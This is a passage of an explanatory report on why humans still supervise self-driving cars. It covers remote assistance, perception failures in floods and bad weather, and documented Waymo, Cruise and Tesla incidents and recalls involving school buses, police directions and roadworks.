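# Open problems in AI that may keep humans supervising self-driving cars

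## What do people still do for cars that drive themselves?

In a self-driving car, a computer steers, brakes and monitors the road. The hardware and software that do all of this within set limits are called an automated driving system, or ADS. Several companies in the United States and China now sell taxi rides in such cars with nobody at the wheel. But staff in distant offices still advise the cars, crews drive out to collect the ones that get stuck, and an employee sits in the driver's seat of many test cars.

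Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, which cites the news site Semafor. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with a Waymo service. In California alone, Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in September, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

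### What the levels promise

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 gives no sustained help. At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while a person watches. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some conditions but may need a person to take over. A Level 4 system also drives only in some conditions but doesn't need a person to take over, and a Level 5 system would drive without those limits. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) covers only Levels 3 to 5.

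For supervision, the important difference is between Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2, if the software misreads the road, only an attentive driver can prevent a crash. Product names don't reliably show how much supervision a car needs. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that the "Full Self-Driving" feature Tesla sells to private owners needs constant human supervision.

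When a Level 4 system cannot or should not keep driving, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition on its own. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash. The usual example is a car parked at the kerb, though a stopped car can also cause problems.

The Level 4 promise holds only inside the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, hours and other conditions the makers designed the system for. A domain can shrink as well as grow. Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas until November 2026, when it paused freeway driving across the country after a ban in California, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

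### One decision, step by step

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane ahead on a two-way street, and a cyclist is coming the other way. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) divide the usual chain of software modules into three blocks: sense, plan and act.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. A localisation module works out where the car is, while a perception module groups the data into objects and labels them as vans, cyclists or kerbs. A prediction module then estimates where each object is going. In the planning stage, a behaviour module picks an action, in this case either waiting behind the van or passing it. A path module draws a collision-free line for that action, and a trajectory module sets the speed along the line. Finally, a control module turns the path and speed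 into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car repeats this cycle continually, so the plan changes if a cyclist speeds up.

An error early in this chain carries through to the later modules. If the software mistakes the parked van for queueing traffic, the behaviour module will make the car wait, perhaps for a very long time, and the modules below it will carry out that instruction correctly.

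Some developers replace most of the chain with a single end-to-end neural network that turns sensor data into a path or control commands. Training on a great many examples of driving adjusts every step at once. Details that a hand-built module would have thrown away, such as the van's driver walking back with keys in hand, can still affect the path. Faults are harder to diagnose, however, because the network has no labelled steps to inspect unless its designers add them. With separate modules, an engineer can look up whether the car failed to detect the cyclist or detected the cyclist but predicted badly.

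### Who does what, from the driver's seat to the roadside

Shi and colleagues use the same three blocks to distinguish two remote jobs. A distant person is doing remote assistance if the car's software processes their input at the sense or plan stage, and remote driving if the input goes straight to the act stage. The distinction doesn't depend on the operator's equipment. For example, an operator could turn a steering wheel to show that they would drive over a dark patch on the road. This would still be assistance if the software used the input only to classify the patch as a shadow, without letting the operator move the car.

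Much of the public detail about these jobs comes from companies' letters to Edward Markey, a US senator. In February 2026 he asked seven American companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how their remote staff work. In their replies, such as *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the companies were describing themselves to a critic, and outsiders have checked few of these accounts. The inquiry did not cover Baidu and Pony.ai, two large Chinese operators, and comparable detail on them is scarce.

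The driver of a Level 2 car is closest to the driving task, seeing the road through the windscreen, with the wheel and pedals within reach, and able to act as fast as human reflexes allow. A safety driver has the same view and controls, but supervises a car meant to drive without help, on behalf of the company testing it. Under California's draft rules, this person sits in the driver's seat, watches the road, and can take over immediately. Motional's cars typically still run with someone on board, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

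A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link, with only camera images to go by. The difficulty is delay, and Markey's staff cite research in which a lag of even 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. A car covers about four metres in that time at 30 mph and a little over one metre at 10 mph, which helps explain Tesla's limits. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, its operators may take direct control only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can never exceed 10 mph. The aim is to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

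Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a fast lane onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Whether this counts as remote driving under the definition above depends on which part of the software receives the prompt, and Waymo did not specify this in its reply.

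Remote assistants do most of the everyday work. At Waymo they see live video from the car's outside cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car detects. Zoox's assistants can also hear sound picked up by the car and see its planned next move. What assistants are allowed to do differs from firm to firm. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, they can give only information and advice. May Mobility's staff can suggest driving choices or approve ones the vehicle has proposed, but its automated driving system can still reject them. Tesla's assistants can nudge a car forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination.

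Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. The person there takes longer than that to look and think, so a full exchange lasts some seconds. That is far too slow to prevent a collision, and the companies say they do not rely on these exchanges to do so. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, its automated driving system should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

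A fleet monitor watches many cars and does not have to wait for a request. Zoox says its assistants monitor the fleet but step into a driving decision only in response to a request from an ADS. Waymo says its agents do not monitor continuously, and Tesla's agents work from a queue of help requests. California's draft definition lets a remote assistant order a car to seek a minimal risk condition, so a monitor who spots trouble might at least be able to give that order. Zoox's letter gives no figure for how quickly a monitor would spot trouble.

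Shi and colleagues think that watching becomes mandatory when an assistant sends a car somewhere it would not have gone by itself. The assistant's guidance may lead the automated driving system (ADS) to disregard an obstacle it had detected, in which case its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. Waymo responds that its ADS refuses unsafe suggestions and that the company checks this with every software release.

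Field crews are the people least involved in the driving until they arrive. They then have the most control, because they can see the scene directly and drive the car away by hand. How soon they arrive depends on traffic, and police sometimes move the car instead. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer in Austin who took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo's front seat, then nearly a minute, while in contact with the company, to disengage the ADS and drive to a nearby garage. Conklin (2026), a lobbyist for California's cities, wrote in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that, as of August 2026, state law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene. By October the state had a rule to penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in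 *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

### One request, from question to next move

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that comes to roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The cones evidently close a lane, but the ADS cannot determine with confidence which one, so it sends a request for confirmation to a pool of human agents. The system matches the request to an agent with the right certificate, who looks at the camera views, rewinds them if necessary, and indicates the closed lane. The ADS stays in control throughout and continues to read its own sensors. It combines the agent's answer with its other information, plans a path through the open lane and moves off, and the agent returns to the pool.

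Waymo told Senator Markey that its automated driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before a remote agent replies, because the scene changes or more sensor data comes in.

In harder cases, the agent proposes a whole path. For example, on a blocked, narrow street, the agent may suggest pulling into a private driveway, which the car would normally avoid, to let a truck through. The ADS can reject the path or wait before following it. One of the company's videos shows a car waiting to follow a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. If no advice gets the car moving, it stays where it is until roadside staff fetch it.

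Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that remote assistance is more than advice. He lists what an assistant may have to decide: how to read an unusual traffic signal, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. His test is whether the remote person's decision can hurt somebody, and wrong answers have already sent cars into situations where it could. His view is compatible with Shi and colleagues' definition. The answer "the light is green" counts as assistance because it enters at the sense stage, but it can still put a car in front of cross traffic.

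All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. But California's public utilities regulator collects data on stops at which remote staff helped. Hubbard found that Waymo's cars made 161,824 such stops in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles.

In February Waymo had around 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove about four million miles a week in total. If the California rate had applied to all those miles, each agent would have handled fewer than two such stops an hour. This estimate is rough because it mixes two periods and leaves out requests that involved no stop, but it is hard to reconcile with either the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars or the idea that the cars can do without them. Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile had fallen over time, but the California rate was flat between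 the second and third quarters.

### Why the people are still there

Some supervision exists because the AI cannot do the task. Around 2021, the transport engineer Steven Shladover predicted in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that cars without a driver on board would still need skilled people for the odd cases that automation cannot handle. The roadworks request is one such case. Such gaps can close. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. By early 2026, after the company had improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share was about 6%. This kind of problem therefore became less common relative to the others, but the shares don't measure how much help the cars need overall.

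Other supervision exists because nobody can yet show that the AI can do the task. A car might already drive well enough to need no safety driver before its maker has the evidence to prove it. California's draft rules call for that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The amount of evidence needed depends on how safe a car has to be, and Shladover saw no agreement on that.

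The remaining reason is law and accountability. Since July 2026 California has required driverless cars to carry a two-way voice link that lets nearby emergency officials reach a remote human operator, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The state's new rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also set licence and training standards for remote drivers and assistants, as Transport Topics reported in *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since loosened that ratio. Human Progress attributes the rule to worries about both safety and taxi drivers' jobs.

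Better software would not by itself remove that kind of duty. The open problems in AI are how to make the cars more capable and how to test whether they are.

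## What do the cars still fail to perceive?

Perception software has to find the objects around the car and work out where there is room to drive. Most of the documented failures involve Waymo, Tesla and Cruise (General Motors' former robotaxi company), because US regulators publish recall filings and crash inquiries. Those documents contain little about Baidu or Pony.ai.

### From sensor data to objects

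Each sensor measures something different. A camera records colour and brightness, so it can tell a red light from a green one, but it doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar produces a cloud of points, each with a known position. Radar produces a coarse picture, but it directly measures how fast something is approaching or receding.

A neural network detects objects in these measurements. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), a study of how far to trust such networks' confidence, describes the usual output as a 3D box around each object, with a class (such as car or pedestrian), a position, a size and an orientation. Tracking and collision-avoidance software then uses the boxes. Other networks do segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel or lidar point. The car can plan a path through the free space, which is the area labelled as road minus whatever the objects occupy.

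Developers usually train these networks on a fixed list of classes, an approach called closed-set detection. As *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains, a detector learns to find the objects on its list and ignore everything else. It gives each box a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a threshold. The detector may therefore give an unlisted object, such as a ladder in the road, a listed label with a high score, or ignore it altogether. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) describes most deployed detectors as closed-set and warns that an ignored object leaves the planner with no reason to slow down or steer away.

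The high scores on wrong labels come partly from how networks calculate confidence. Many use a formula called softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each class's raw score and then divides each result by their total. Suppose the ladder gets a raw score of 4 for "cyclist", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "car". Softmax turns this into a 94% probability of "cyclist". The ladder doesn't have to look much like a cyclist, as long as the other classes fit worse, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and the list has no entry for "none of these".

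When a well-calibrated network reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Real networks tend to be right less often. In tests reported in *Invascal* (2026), a standard lidar segmentation network was clearly overconfident and rarely gave low confidence scores.

Engineers can lower the threshold so that the detector keeps more boxes, but some will be false alarms, and a car that brakes for shadows endangers the traffic behind it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) gives a rule for this trade-off. If missing a real object is as bad as λ false alarms, the detector should keep every box whose probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). When one miss is as bad as nine false alarms, for example, the cut-off is 10%. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, so overconfidence undermines it. Taylor and colleagues also point out that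 a miss leaves no trace while the car is running. Nothing then prompts the car to ask a person for help.

### Water and wet concrete

A flooded lane is flat and continuous, so an object detector has nothing raised to put a box around. The camera may capture little more than a reflection of the sky, and lidar pulses can bounce off the surface and away from the car. Neither sensor directly measures the water's depth, but the software has to distinguish a wet road that cars can drive on from water deep enough to carry a car away.

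An empty Waymo failed to handle this difference properly in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Waymo described the incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

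So the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The Next Web attributed this to a decision system with no hard-stop condition for water. Adding one would not be enough, because a car that stopped for all water would stop for puddles. The software also needs some estimate of depth, or at least some sign that the road ahead is impassable.

Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The interim remedy in the filing changed only where and when the cars could drive, although Electrek (2026) compared it to a smartphone patch. Waymo tightened its weather-related controls and altered the cars' maps to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. The filing describes no change to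 what a car does when it encounters water. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards" (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still in development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

A restriction of this kind works only if the company knows in time where the water will be. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC, 2026) that the flooding had started before any flash flood advisory was issued. Another Waymo, carrying one of the newspaper's videographers, got stuck three times, and a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

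Waymo then suspended its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had been without service since late April, and Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) counted six cities in total. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week. AJC reported Waymo's statement that only one car there had needed recovery and that the storm had delayed "a handful" of others. These numbers are small, but the interim remedy had failed within a month of its introduction, in the kind of weather Waymo had designed it for.

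Wet concrete causes a similar problem. In August 2023 an empty Cruise car drove into a section of a San Francisco street that workers had just paved, and its front wheels sank. The city had to repave the section at Cruise's expense, according to Autoblog (2023). Fresh concrete is smooth and level, much like the finished road, but the crew had put out cones, and workers with flags stood at each end of the block, as reported in Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023). Roadworks can be difficult to recognise even without wet concrete. NHTSA (2026) published a later Waymo recall involving cars that failed to recognise construction zones on freeways.

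A person watching the same video remotely would very probably have stopped the Cruise car, because the cones and flags make the scene easy to understand. Floods are harder to judge. A remote person might notice that the kerbs have disappeared or that other cars have stalled, but the video does not show them the depth either, and human drivers also misjudge floods. In both cases, a person could have helped only by looking before the car drove in. Waymo's recall filing mentions no request for remote help in San Antonio.

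### Unfamiliar objects, and familiar ones in odd places

By 2023 San Francisco's fire department had logged dozens of incidents in which driverless cars interfered with its crews. In some, the cars ran over fire hoses, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*. A hose across a street is low and thin, and most streets never have one. It isn't clear from this account whether the cars failed to detect the hoses or detected them and treated them as harmless.

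Traffic cones are far more common in training data, but they also caused trouble when people put them on the bonnets of robotaxis. Jalopnik's *A Robotaxi Drove Itself Into Wet Cement On A Construction Site* mentions cars "glitching out" when this happened. The detector may well label such a cone correctly. But a cone normally marks a place on the road to avoid, and this one stays directly in front of the car wherever it goes, so a planner that follows the usual rule finds no clear path.

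For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) drove a car with six cameras and a lidar through 52 scenes to measure how well software copes with unfamiliar objects. In some scenes they placed objects such as cardboard boxes, ladders, office chairs and shopping carts on or beside the road, and they also recorded unusual objects they came across by chance. They trained segmentation models on 19 known classes, leaving out the unusual objects. They then tested whether the models could flag the lidar points that belonged to an unknown object while still labelling everything else correctly.

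Yan and colleagues found that the models did substantially worse once unknown objects were involved than when labelling known classes. They concluded that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current 3D perception. The test set has little data from bad conditions, with two sequences at night and two in snow, each pair making up about 350 of the 3,759 frames. The models also come from research groups, and robotaxi companies may have better ones.

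Many methods for flagging unfamiliar input look for signs that the network is uncertain. In *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), one such measure worked less well when an unknown input closely resembled a known class, because the uncertainty scores for the two overlapped. The companies' models are likely to have this problem too. A shop mannequin on the back of a lorry might look so much like a pedestrian that the network's uncertainty score stays low.

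Lidar is a partial safeguard because solid objects reflect its pulses whether or not the network can classify them. A car can treat any unexplained cluster of points as an obstacle, but if it always does, it will also brake for road spray, exhaust fumes and drifting plastic bags. It has to identify roughly what a thing is to decide whether to stop for it, steer around it or drive through it.

A remote person has the greatest advantage over the car on this problem. People can recognise a ladder from an odd angle, and they know that it is rigid and a paper bag is not. A remote assistant would immediately recognise a cone on the bonnet, although someone at the scene would still have to remove it. But at companies where assistants wait for requests, they can help only if the car sends one. It will probably do so if it stops because it can't identify an object, but if it has mislabelled the object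 with high confidence, it will keep driving.

### Rain, fog, glare and dust

In bad weather, the sensors may collect too little information about objects that the software would otherwise recognise easily. Fog and dust scatter light and reduce the contrast in a camera image, and a low sun can turn part of the image white. Lidar emits its own light, so darkness does not affect it much, but droplets and dust reflect some of its pulses before they reach the objects ahead. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through fog and dust with little loss.

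When image quality drops, a detector gives real objects lower confidence scores and misses those that fall below its threshold. Taylor and colleagues measured this with a widely used camera detector. They set the threshold so that it missed at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, with the same threshold, it missed between 28% and 36%. Lowering the threshold brought misses back down to 20% but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any car to drive with. The detector had general-purpose training and processed only one image at a time. Robotaxis combine several sensors over many frames, so they should do considerably better, but they face the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms.

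The largest public investigation of this problem concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a Level 2 system that needs a driver's constant attention. NHTSA opened it in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it was looking at nine crashes, one of them fatal, and it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents and has not yet reached a final finding.

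FSD relies on cameras alone, and Tesla built a separate function to detect when their view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA is concerned that this function fails. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

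NHTSA defines poor visibility fairly narrowly in this inquiry. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, describes it as airborne matter or light that the car cannot clear and that stops the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. The definition still covers glare, fog and dust, which the agency considers relatively common. The agency also wrote that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle, or that they had to intervene.

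A remote assistant would add little here. If sunlight has washed out the camera image, the assistant sees the same image, and compression for the wireless link may make it worse. An assistant who can also see a 3D picture from lidar or radar has more information. So does a driver in the car, who can squint, lower a sun visor or look from a slightly different angle. But the Tesla crashes show that having a person in the driver's seat isn't always enough, because drivers who can see the road may not realise that the software has failed to detect something.

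### Are cameras enough?

The Tesla investigation is relevant to a long-running dispute about sensors. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and its cars now rely on cameras alone, while Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar and radar together.

Supporters of the camera-only approach point out that people drive by sight. They argue that the real limit is how well the software interprets images, which should improve with more training data, and that cameras are cheap enough to put on millions of cars. Adding other sensors also produces conflicting readings that the software has to resolve. A metal sign above the road can produce a radar echo much like that of a stopped car, and braking hard for it on a freeway is dangerous. Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that it had made a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" that eliminates the loss of camera performance from glare. NHTSA has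 asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the software versions that include it.

Different kinds of sensor fail in different conditions, which is the argument for using several. If the camera shows an empty road but the radar shows a stationary vehicle, one of them is wrong, and the car has a reason to slow down. A camera-only car has to use the poor images themselves to detect that it cannot see properly. NHTSA has also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the document's contents would be.

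Neither side has a clean comparison. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires mileage, and the July letter asks Tesla for monthly figures in each driving mode, which would help. NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data may also have hidden some crashes. Waymo's record reflects its maps and limited service areas as well as its sensors.

In the Tesla crashes where the software missed the vehicle ahead, a second way of measuring distance might have caught the error. But the San Antonio flood shows that a car with all three sensors can still respond wrongly to what it detects.

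### People hidden from view

Ordinary cameras and lidar can't see through a parked SUV. When a person steps out from behind one, the car can react to them only once part of them is visible, but it can slow down beforehand in case someone is there. A collision can therefore happen because the car detected the person late, failed to anticipate them, or both.

A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows the difference. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph past a queue of five vehicles near an elementary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue, walked to the front of it and hurried into the road, behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National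 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and recommends safety measures. In NHTSA's earlier summary, she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB drew on video from the school and the car.

Waymo defended the car's reaction in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), saying that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car reacted very well once it could see her.

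In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would investigate whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" in the moments before that, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The speed limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so by a rough calculation, braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one travelling at 15 mph in the same distance. This assumes that the girl would have appeared equally far ahead of the slower car.

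Waymo's 14 mph figure doesn't show whether the car should have been going more slowly. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's system in reconstructed fatal crashes, separates avoiding a conflict from responding once one has begun, and uses Waymo's older human model to examine only the response. The Santa Monica figure came from that older model too, as *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reported. The comparison estimates how a human in the same situation as the car would have reacted, but a careful parent might have been driving past the school at 10 mph.

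In June 2026 Waymo introduced a newer model that can represent this kind of caution. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which was developed at Waymo and Delft University of Technology. It simulates a driver who keeps updating their beliefs about what other people might do and picks actions that make unpleasant surprises less likely. According to Waymo (2026), it can show how a competent driver anticipates a risk and so avoids the conflict altogether. Waymo's announcement did not include a new figure for Santa Monica, and both federal investigations were still open at the time.

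A person watching the car's video remotely could not have seen the girl any sooner than the car did. The car was travelling at 17 mph, or about 7.6 metres per second, which left no time to consult that person. The Waymo agent who dealt with the crash from Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. People could have helped earlier by marking the streets around the school as places to avoid or drive through very slowly at drop-off time.

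## Why are temporary rules and human directions hard for them?

A police officer can wave traffic through a red light, and a row of cones can close a lane that maps show as open. When a school bus stops and extends its stop sign, drivers who would normally have right of way must wait. In each case, someone with authority has temporarily suspended an ordinary rule. A self-driving car can detect everything in the scene correctly and still act wrongly, because the correct action depends on who is in charge at that moment and what they want. Waymo filed four recalls over errors of this kind between December 2025 and November 2026.

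### From a raised hand to a new plan

When an officer directs traffic at a junction where the lights still work, the car must first notice the officer's signal. Gesture-recognition software commonly estimates the positions of a person's joints in each video frame, then classifies the movement across frames, because a single image of a raised arm could show someone stopping traffic or hailing a taxi.

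The car must then judge whether the person has authority. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveys incidents in which driverless cars mishandled people and emergencies. It lists the cues human drivers rely on, including uniforms, flashing lights and barricades. One cue is rarely enough, since a high-visibility vest might belong to an officer, a road worker or a cyclist.

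The car must next interpret the gesture. An officer's beckoning hand applies to only one line of cars, and those cars may pass the red light but must still give way to pedestrians. The planning software then has to act on the changed rule. If its designers made a red light an absolute barrier, it can't produce the path the officer wants, even if the earlier steps succeeded. Finally, the car has to remember the instruction, because a passing lorry may hide the officer for several seconds.

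Errors accumulate across these five steps. If each step worked 98% of the time and failed independently of the others, the car would get the whole sequence right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). A high score on a test of gesture recognition alone would therefore overstate how reliably a car obeys an officer.

Tandon and colleagues argue that the usual division into perception, planning and control doesn't explicitly model these abilities. Developers train the software mainly on traffic that follows defined rules, and the data rarely includes scenes in which a person overrides them. In one of the survey's cases, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car in 2022 for driving at night without headlights. The car stopped, moved forward after the officer walked away, and then stopped again with its hazard lights on. Speakers at a 2024 California hearing described another car that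 drove away from police during a stop.

It is hard to tell from outside which step failed in such cases. If a car pulls away when the officer leaves, its software may have lost the instruction or treated the officer's departure as permission to go.

Obeying too readily is also a risk. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* what a car should do when someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. A cautious design might obey almost anyone who signals "stop" but require strong evidence of authority before it obeys "go", since a needless stop usually does less harm than driving into cross traffic. But any prankster could then stop a car, and the car might hesitate when a real officer wants it to move out of an ambulance's way.

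### School buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. Other states have similar laws. Most of the public evidence on how driverless cars follow these laws comes from Austin and Atlanta.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and its crossing control arm, a bar at the front that makes children walk further ahead of the bus. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side, past the stop arm. This account comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on 17 October. NHTSA knew of only this incident, from a media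 report. But Waymo's system was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Some Waymo cars that were waiting for school buses moved off because of a software change, not because they failed to detect the buses, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature had caused no trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and move off to clear the path.

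So the car noticed the bus and at first responded correctly. It then misinterpreted the situation, and as a result its plan put the rule against obstructing a bus above the rule to stay put. Waymo's engineers did not intend to change how the cars treated school buses, but a change to the prediction software gave an older feature a new effect. Such interactions are hard to foresee when a company tests each part separately.

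Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in these events. A safety committee approved an urgent update on 30 October, and the company installed it between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

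Violations continued in Austin, where school bus cameras record passing cars. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, told Waymo in a November 2025 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, that the school district had documented 19 incidents. She asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a lawyer for the district wrote that five of the 19 happened after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November. Some of those five may have involved cars still without the update, since installation took until 17 November.

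That explanation doesn't work for later cases. The district reported another violation on 1 December (CBT News, *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*), and by late January it had documented 23 (Education Week, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy had worked. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the software update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

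In one of the later violations, on 12 January 2026, the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". So the update may have removed the defect Waymo described but left other ways for a car to pass a bus illegally. NHTSA intends to determine the causes of the violations.

In a reply that Bot Mutiny quotes, Waymo says it has made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and police can issue a citation only if someone has recorded the violation.

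### Freeway roadworks

Road crews direct traffic with cones and closure signs. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The crews had planned these closures in advance, so the cars could in principle have been given this information before they set out. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better ways to learn of closures and respond to them.

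A month later, on 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, according to its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

Elliot Slade was a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars. According to his account, which The Washington Times (2026) took from a local television station, the car began to behave strangely near a merge and then accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane. He said it was doing 70 mph towards what looked like trucks and police, and that nobody answered when he and his fiancée tried to reach Waymo. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area, and a company representative then called.

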